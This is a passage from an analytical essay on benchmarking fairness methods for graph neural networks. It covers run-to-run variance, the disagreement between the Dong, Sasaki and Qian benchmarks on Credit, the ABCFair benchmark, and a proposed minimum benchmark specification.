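The rerun had a smaller ΔSP and lower accuracy on all three graphs. Its ΔEO was also smaller on the two Pokec graphs, so it seems to have reached a different balance between fairness and accuracy there. But ΔEO rose from 4.6 to 5.3 points on NBA. Nijdam and colleagues followed the original authors' advice to train for 10,000 epochs on Pokec instead of the published 500. They also seeded random operations that the original code had left unseeded.

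Following the original study, the researchers reported the best result from a grid of 27 settings. If researchers choose the best setting by its test score, the reported gap will be too small. On the NBA dataset, a single gap averages 6.2 points, but the smallest of 27 independent gaps would average about 0.3. Results from neighbouring settings are correlated, so the real effect would be weaker.

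### How many runs and splits are enough?

Researchers in this field typically average three or five runs. If ΔSP varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval around the mean is ±7.5 points with three runs, ±3.7 with five, ±2.1 with ten and ±1.4 with twenty. (This assumes roughly normal variation, which is doubtful for gaps near zero.)

Repeated runs on one test set measure only the randomness of training. Every score comes from the same 250 clients, so averaging the runs doesn't reduce the sampling error. Using different splits helps, but the splits reuse the same people, so confidence intervals that treat them as independent will be too narrow.

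Comparing two methods on the same clients removes some of the noise. If the methods give different predictions for 10% of German's test clients, with no tendency to favour either group, the standard error of the difference between their signed gaps is 4.3 points, compared with 8.8 for separate test sets. Cross-validation, which rotates the test set until every client has been in it once, reduces the 4.3 points to about 2.2. The 95% interval is still ±4 points, so more training runs on German can't reliably separate methods whose gaps differ by less than that. To measure one model's gap with a standard error of one point, a lender would need about 9,800 test clients with German's mix of men and women.

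A credible comparison needs at least ten splits, and preferably twenty, with several training seeds on each. Every method should use the same splits, the same selection rule and a similar amount of tuning. The paper should give a confidence interval for the difference between methods, allowing for the overlap between splits.

A shared benchmark should also report the signed gap for each run. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, CrossWalk, a method that learns from random walks through the graph, has a mean ΔSP of 0.35 points on German, with a standard deviation of 1.75 over three runs. As with one of FatraGNN's results, a spread this large is possible only if some of the gaps were negative. Gaps of +2.0, +0.55 and −1.5 would fit, and their average ignoring sign is 1.35 points, almost four times the published figure.

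Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used a more careful procedure, five-fold cross-validation, but their results still had considerable uncertainty. One of their methods had a mean ΔSP of 5.1 points across datasets, with a spread of 8.8. They conclude that they can't claim state-of-the-art performance given their error bars.

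## What comparative benchmarks found and what they should fix

Papers that introduce a fairness method usually compare it with a few other methods under settings the developers choose. *Grad2Fair*, from July 2026, compares its method with three fairness baselines (FairGKD, Fairwos and FDKD), none of which appear in either of the field's two large benchmarks. Benchmarks are meant to solve this by running many methods under one protocol.

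### Ten methods on seven graphs

Dong and colleagues released their benchmark as a preprint in 2024 and published a version at the KDD conference in 2025. They used PyGDebias, their Python library of fairness methods and datasets, to run ten methods, seven for group fairness and three for individual fairness. For each method, they searched a grid of hyperparameters, kept the setting with the lowest validation loss and averaged three runs.

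Five of the seven graphs were already in common use. The other two, AMiner-S and AMiner-L, are co-authorship networks of 39,424 and 129,726 researchers. Each researcher's features come from the abstracts of their papers, the label is their main research field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent where they work. The benchmark uses binary labels and sensitive attributes, but the description of the graphs omits how fields and continents were each reduced to two groups.

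FairWalk and CrossWalk had the best average ranks on ΔSP and ΔEO. Both adapt DeepWalk, which learns each node's embedding from random walks along the links and ignores node features. FairWalk balances the groups at each step of a walk, and CrossWalk steers walks across group boundaries. Dong and colleagues attribute the two methods' small gaps partly to ignoring node features, which can contain bias. Weak prediction is another explanation for the small gaps on some of the graphs.

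| Graph | AUC (%), vanilla GNN | AUC (%), FairWalk | ΔSP, vanilla GNN | ΔSP, FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 67.4 | 54.1 | 32.4 | 3.4 |
| Credit | 62.6 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| AMiner-S | 82.0 | 65.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| AMiner-L | 86.8 | 88.7 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

On German and Credit, FairWalk is only slightly better than random guessing, which would also produce small gaps. On AMiner-L, it beats the GNN on both measures, so the improvement there looks real.

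The benchmark's guide for practitioners recommends FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit and NIFTY for balancing AUC and group fairness. This advice seems to come from very few graphs. EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs and both AMiner graphs, and Dong and colleagues averaged ranks only over graphs without such failures. All the group fairness methods finished on just three graphs, German, Credit and Recidivism, whose links are artificial. If we add the average ranks for AUC and ΔSP on those three, the same four methods have the best totals.

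A developer with a real social network might prefer FairGNN, even though it ranks below all four in that calculation. It finished running on three of the real networks (the two Pokec graphs and AMiner-S) and beat the vanilla GNN on AUC, ΔSP and ΔEO on all three. On Pokec-z, for example, its AUC was 69.5%, compared with 64.2% for the vanilla GNN, and its ΔSP was 2.1 points, compared with 10.4.

EDITS and REDRESS were the slowest methods in the benchmark, because EDITS optimises the links of the whole graph and REDRESS re-ranks all the nodes in every epoch.

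### Graphs made from encyclopaedic data

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts about people, places and other things as links between them. For *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (October 2025), Yuya Sasaki extracted the people from three knowledge graphs, YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, and linked people who had a recorded relationship, such as parent and child. Each person's features are facts such as religion or academic degree.

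| Graph | People | People with a label and a sensitive attribute | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 127,752 | 57,200 | Politics or academia, or the arts | Western or other nationality |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | 3,257 | Politics or academia, or the arts | Western or other nationality |
| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 85,725 | Politician or not | Gender |

The methods, backbones and stopping rules from the previous section make 96 configurations, which Sasaki tested on these three graphs and six older ones. Some configurations failed on some graphs. For each graph, Sasaki calculated the correlation between performance and the fairness gaps across configurations. A positive correlation means that more accurate configurations tended to have larger gaps.

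| Graph | Accuracy and ΔSP | Accuracy and ΔEO |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Recidivism | 0.11 | −0.52 |
| Pokec-n, small | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Pokec-z, small | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Pokec-n, large | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Pokec-z, large | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| DBpedia | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| YAGO | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Wikidata | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Sasaki concludes that knowledge graphs have a clearer trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the older graphs. The correlations between accuracy and the fairness gaps are strong, but they don't show that a developer has to give up accuracy to reduce the gaps. They would also be positive if some configurations had failed to learn anything, since a model that gives everyone the same label has low accuracy and no gap.

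On Wikidata, the vanilla GCN seems to have had a ΔSP of only 2.0 points because it labelled almost everyone a politician. With the stopping rule that maximises accuracy, it was 67.1% accurate, and about 66.8% of the labelled people are politicians. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it gave about 98% of people that label. FairSIN reached 73.0% accuracy with a ΔSP of 21.1 points, but the larger gap doesn't show that it made the model less fair. Because 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 56 points. A model with FairSIN's overall error rates would have a gap of about 14 points even if those rates were equal for men and women.

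Base rates can't explain the trade-off on YAGO, where they differ by only two points. FairDrop, which removes links that contribute to bias, halved the vanilla GCN's ΔSP of 24.4 points. However, two of its five runs probably gave everyone the same label, which makes ΔSP zero. The published means and spreads for accuracy, F1, ΔSP and ΔEO all fit two such runs and three ordinary ones with a ΔSP of about 21 points. If so, FairDrop reduced ΔSP by about 3.5 points in the ordinary runs, and the rest of the improvement came from including the two zeros in the average.

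(The spreads need some decoding. Sasaki reports variances, apparently calculated on a scale from 0 to 1 and then multiplied by 100. A printed "±0.08" therefore means a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points.)

### Misinformation and hypergraphs

Fairness results also vary in related tasks. In *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024) built networks of 9,892 Reddit users and 47,712 Twitter users. The task is to find users who share more links to misinformation sites than to real news, and the sensitive attribute is whether a user shares more links to right-leaning sites than to left-leaning ones. The label and the sensitive attribute therefore come from the same posts.

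Across most of the detectors, ΔEO rose roughly linearly with detection performance, even after Neo and colleagues added fairness methods. EDITS raised both accuracy and unfairness for three of the four detectors on Twitter. FairWalk reduced the gaps, but sometimes by making the detector nearly useless. On Reddit, it cut the ΔSP of a detector called CONAD from 13.2 points to 2.5, but AUC fell from 60.8% to 51.7%.

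Measured fairness also depended on the sensitive attribute. For VGOD, another detector, ΔEO on Twitter was about 11 points for both political leaning and gender, but 5.5 for age.

*DHG-Bench* (2025) tests models for hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes. An MLP ranked best on both fairness measures and worst on accuracy. HCHA, a hypergraph model, was the fairest on the Credit dataset by both measures but among the three least fair on the German dataset.

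### Three answers for Credit

Three benchmarks include a vanilla GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY on a graph called Credit.

| | Dong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links listed | 200,526 | 1,421,858 | 304,754 |
| Selected model | Lowest validation loss | Smallest gaps within 10% of the best performance | Highest accuracy |
| Runs | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy of vanilla GCN (%) | 76.4 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
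| ΔSP of vanilla GCN | 20.6 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| ΔSP of FairGNN | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| ΔSP of NIFTY | 12.5 | 8.6 | 4.7 |

FairGNN has the smallest gap in the first two columns and the vanilla GCN has the largest. In the third column, the vanilla GCN has the smallest gap, but the differences are well within the spread between runs.

The third column probably differs because its models approved nearly everyone. The vanilla GCN's accuracy was 78.15%, compared with 77.9% for a model that always predicts the positive class. Its published F1 of 65.4% is impossible at that accuracy, so the table's F1 and AUC rows must be swapped. If its F1 was instead 87.5%, the value in the other row, the model approved about 97% of clients. By the same calculation, the GCN tested by Qian and colleagues approved about 76%.

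A model that refuses only 3% of clients can't have a large ΔSP on this graph, but it can still refuse one group at a much higher rate than the other. Sasaki's GCN refused about 6.5% of the smaller age group and 2.7% of the larger one, a ratio of 2.4. If Qian and colleagues' GCN also disadvantaged the smaller group, it refused about 34% and 23%, a ratio of 1.5. In that case, Sasaki's GCN has the smaller ΔSP but the more unequal ratio of refusals.

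FairGNN's result in the first column is also less precise than it looks. Its ΔSP is 2.51 with a standard deviation of 5.61 over three runs, which is possible only if positive and negative gaps partly cancelled out. Ignoring their signs, the average gap would be at least 3.4 points. Its accuracy is listed as 79.9% with a standard deviation of 14.1, so at least one run must have reached 88%, which is hard to reconcile with an average AUC of 56.7%.

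We can infer that FairGNN reduced a large gap on two graphs made from the Credit records, under two selection rules, but not how large a reduction to expect elsewhere. Sasaki's result doesn't show that the method fails, because the vanilla model's gap was already small. We also can't tell how much of the difference between the columns comes from the links, the selection rule, the tuning or the test clients. Running all three selection rules on all three versions of the graph with the same code could separate the effect of the links from that of the selection rule.

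### How a summary chooses the winner

Different ways of combining the same scores can produce different winners. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues averaged the accuracy and ΔSP of 28 models over five datasets. On these averages, four models are on the Pareto front, meaning that for each of them, no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ΔSP | Distance to the ideal model |
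|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 66.75 | 3.73 | 33.61 |
| Gen-FSP | 67.53 | 4.69 | 33.00 |
| Reweighting | 70.30 | 5.20 | 30.52 |
| Reject option | 71.44 | 8.85 | 30.59 |

Undersampling drops some training nodes to balance the groups. Reject option changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Gen-FSP is one of the paper's own methods. Two others, Diag-FVP and Diag-FSF, are on the Pareto front according to the text, but in the table, on both measures, Gen-FSP beats one of them and reweighting beats the other.

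Reject option has the highest accuracy, undersampling the lowest ΔSP, and reweighting the shortest distance to the ideal. All three leads are small compared with the spreads, but they show how the top-ranked method depends on the choice of summary. Suppose we score each model by its accuracy minus $w$ times its ΔSP, where $w$ is the number of points of accuracy we would give up to reduce ΔSP by one point. Reject option scores highest if $w$ is below 0.31, reweighting if it is between 0.31 and 2.4, and undersampling if it is above 2.4. Gen-FSP never scores highest, although it is on the Pareto front.

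Average ranks avoid an explicit exchange rate, but they count a difference of 0.01 points the same as one of 10 points, and the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are in the table. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, CrossWalk has an average ΔSP rank of 3.0 and FairWalk 3.3 on the three graphs that every method could handle. If we remove FairEdit and FairVGNN, which ran out of memory on larger graphs, CrossWalk's average becomes 2.7 and FairWalk's 2.3, which puts FairWalk ahead even though neither method's scores have changed.

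A Pareto front doesn't depend on weights, but it may not narrow the choice much. Sasaki used five measures and found 42 Pareto-optimal configurations on DBpedia, out of at most 72 that ran. The more measures there are, the more likely a model is to be on the front because it does well on just one of them. A model that approves everyone will often be on the front because no other model can have smaller gaps. Fronts based on averages also don't account for uncertainty, so a lead of 0.1 points can remove a model that is effectively tied.

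It helps to draw a front of accuracy against fairness for each method, because comparing the fronts shows whether one method is better over the whole range or its developers just chose a different balance between the two. Dong and colleagues drew one for FairGNN on Credit by plotting AUC against ΔEO for all the hyperparameter settings they tried.

### The case for a common protocol

The main argument for common datasets and protocols is that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the method only if everything else is the same. On the Credit dataset, nearly everything differed. Shared splits also remove some sampling noise.

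A fixed protocol also limits selective reporting. Suppose a new method is no fairer than the old one, and a researcher can choose among three graphs, three selection rules and two backbones to compare them. If each of the 18 possible comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, and they are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one will. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but even an honest researcher can find a false difference this way.

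The argument for reporting several measures is that a common protocol can't settle the moral question of whether equal approval rates matter more than equal error rates. Reporting only ΔSP puts equal approval rates first for everyone who uses the benchmark. If the benchmark reports each group's approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, readers can calculate the gaps they care about.

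### Fairness depends on context

An obvious objection is that no single test can suit loans, bail and friend recommendations. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, agree that naming the best method for each dataset has limited practical value, and propose a benchmark for tabular data that adapts to the user's problem. The user specifies four things:

- whether the method can change the data, the training or only the outputs;
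- how to divide people into groups;
- which fairness measure to use;
- whether the output is a score or a yes-or-no decision.

The benchmark then reports the best performance each method achieves while keeping unfairness below a chosen limit. For a statistic such as the approval rate, Defrance and colleagues define the violation as

$$\max_q \left| \frac{\gamma_q}{\bar{\gamma}} - 1 \right|$$

where $\gamma_q$ is the rate in group $q$ and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the overall rate. The lender who approved 60 of 100 clients in group A and 34 of 100 in group B has an overall rate of 47%, so the violation is 0.28.

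How well a method did in the benchmark depended on the user's choices, such as whether the output was a yes-or-no decision or a score. One of the ten methods, Error Parity, sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. In a task based on US census data, Defrance and colleagues required yes-or-no decisions with a fairness violation of at most 0.30 for every attribute. Only two methods met this limit, and Error Parity was the more accurate, with 78.3% against 72.3%. When the output was a score, Error Parity's AUC was about 68%, while a method designed for scores reached 81.2%.

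*ABCFair* is a good model for graph benchmarks because it standardises the procedure and leaves the value judgements to the user. A graph version would need further options, such as whether a lender may use the sensitive attributes of a client's neighbours. It would also take a lot of computation, since Defrance and colleagues had to train each method at many strengths to find models that met each limit.

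Context also affects whether accuracy is a good measure. Defrance and colleagues used data on 856 pupils with two sets of labels, people's guesses about how the pupils would do and the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the guesses, which are presumably more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The dataset is small, but it shows that an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy can come from biased test labels. The graph benchmarks described here can't check for this because they have only one set of labels.

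### Binary attributes

Another objection is that a popular benchmark makes its simplifications permanent. Dong et al. and Sasaki both use binary labels and attributes, which Sasaki lists as a limitation. Qian et al. criticise merging several labels into two because it can misrepresent the original data. Once hundreds of papers report results for "Western" and "non-Western" people, a researcher who wants finer groups has no earlier results to compare with.

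Measuring fairness between only two groups can hide larger violations, as the census task shows. A model trained without any fairness method had a violation of 0.046 for average scores with two groups. This rose to 0.17 when Defrance and colleagues considered several attributes separately, and to 0.48 when they considered every combination of those attributes.

Benchmarks that reduce nationality, age and continent to two groups each should be changed rather than abandoned, since individual papers mostly make the same simplification. A benchmark can keep the original values in its files and report results for finer groups alongside the binary ones. Small groups will still be a problem, because a fifth of DBpedia's labelled people is about 650, and dividing them into dozens of nationalities would leave some groups with almost nobody.

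### Overfitting to the benchmark

Developers also adjust their methods to score well on the benchmark. They may pick the version that happens to do best on the test nodes, or one that has small gaps between groups because it approves nearly everyone.

I think this is the strongest of the three objections, because the problem gets worse as a benchmark succeeds. But it already applies to current practice. Developers have reused Credit, German and Pokec for years, and the labels are public, so these datasets can't serve as a hidden test. A shared benchmark could at least keep some new graphs private and run submitted code on them. It could also generate graphs using Qian and colleagues' method with unpublished link probabilities, though success on generated graphs may not carry over to real ones.

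Benchmarks need regular additions as well. PyGDebias, according to Sasaki, covers methods available up to 2022, and Sasaki's newest methods are from 2024.

### A minimum specification

The following would be enough for a useful first version for node classification. The exact numbers are judgement calls.

1. Use at least five graphs: two real networks on which a GNN beats an MLP (such as Pokec-z and Occupation), one semi-synthetic graph on which it doesn't (such as Recidivism), one generated graph with known biases, and one private graph.
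2. Publish a fixed file for every public graph. State the number of links, counting each pair once and leaving out self-links, and the number of nodes with each combination of label and sensitive attribute. These counts expose mistakes. Neo and colleagues, for example, list a correlation of 0.51 between age and the label on Credit, and Sasaki lists 0.08, but Sasaki's own counts give 0.04.
3. Publish at least ten splits into training, validation and test nodes, and run every method on all of them with three random seeds.
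4. Include four baselines: a model that gives everyone the same label, an MLP, a vanilla GCN, and the same GCN with a separate cut-off for each group. According to Defrance and colleagues, Cruz and Hardt showed that methods which change the data or the training can't achieve a better trade-off than well-chosen group cut-offs on the best available classifiers. Such cut-offs may be illegal in some settings, but they show what is achievable.
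5. Allow every method 50 hyperparameter settings and the same limits on time and memory. Report failed runs separately, including runs that give everyone the same label.
6. Select models on validation data only. For limits of 2, 5 and 10 points on ΔSP, choose the model with the highest balanced accuracy that meets the limit, then do the same for ΔEO. If no model meets a limit, leave the entry blank.
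7. Report accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC, and each group's approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. Give gaps with their signs and confidence intervals. Add the flip rate, instability for each group, and NDCG@10 with a published similarity matrix.
8. Show results for each sensitive attribute separately and for combinations of attributes wherever the groups are large enough.
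9. Release the trained models and every public test node's score, label and attributes, so that others can try different cut-offs and measures without training anything again.
10. Publish Pareto fronts with their uncertainty instead of one overall ranking. Anyone who combines the measures into a single score should state the exchange rate.

Trying 50 settings on ten splits of five graphs takes 2,500 training runs for each method, not counting the extra seeds. This is feasible for a GCN on graphs of this size, but not for a method as slow as BIND, which finished on only two of Sasaki's nine graphs. The benchmark should list such a method as unfinished on the graphs it can't handle and leave it out of any average over all five.
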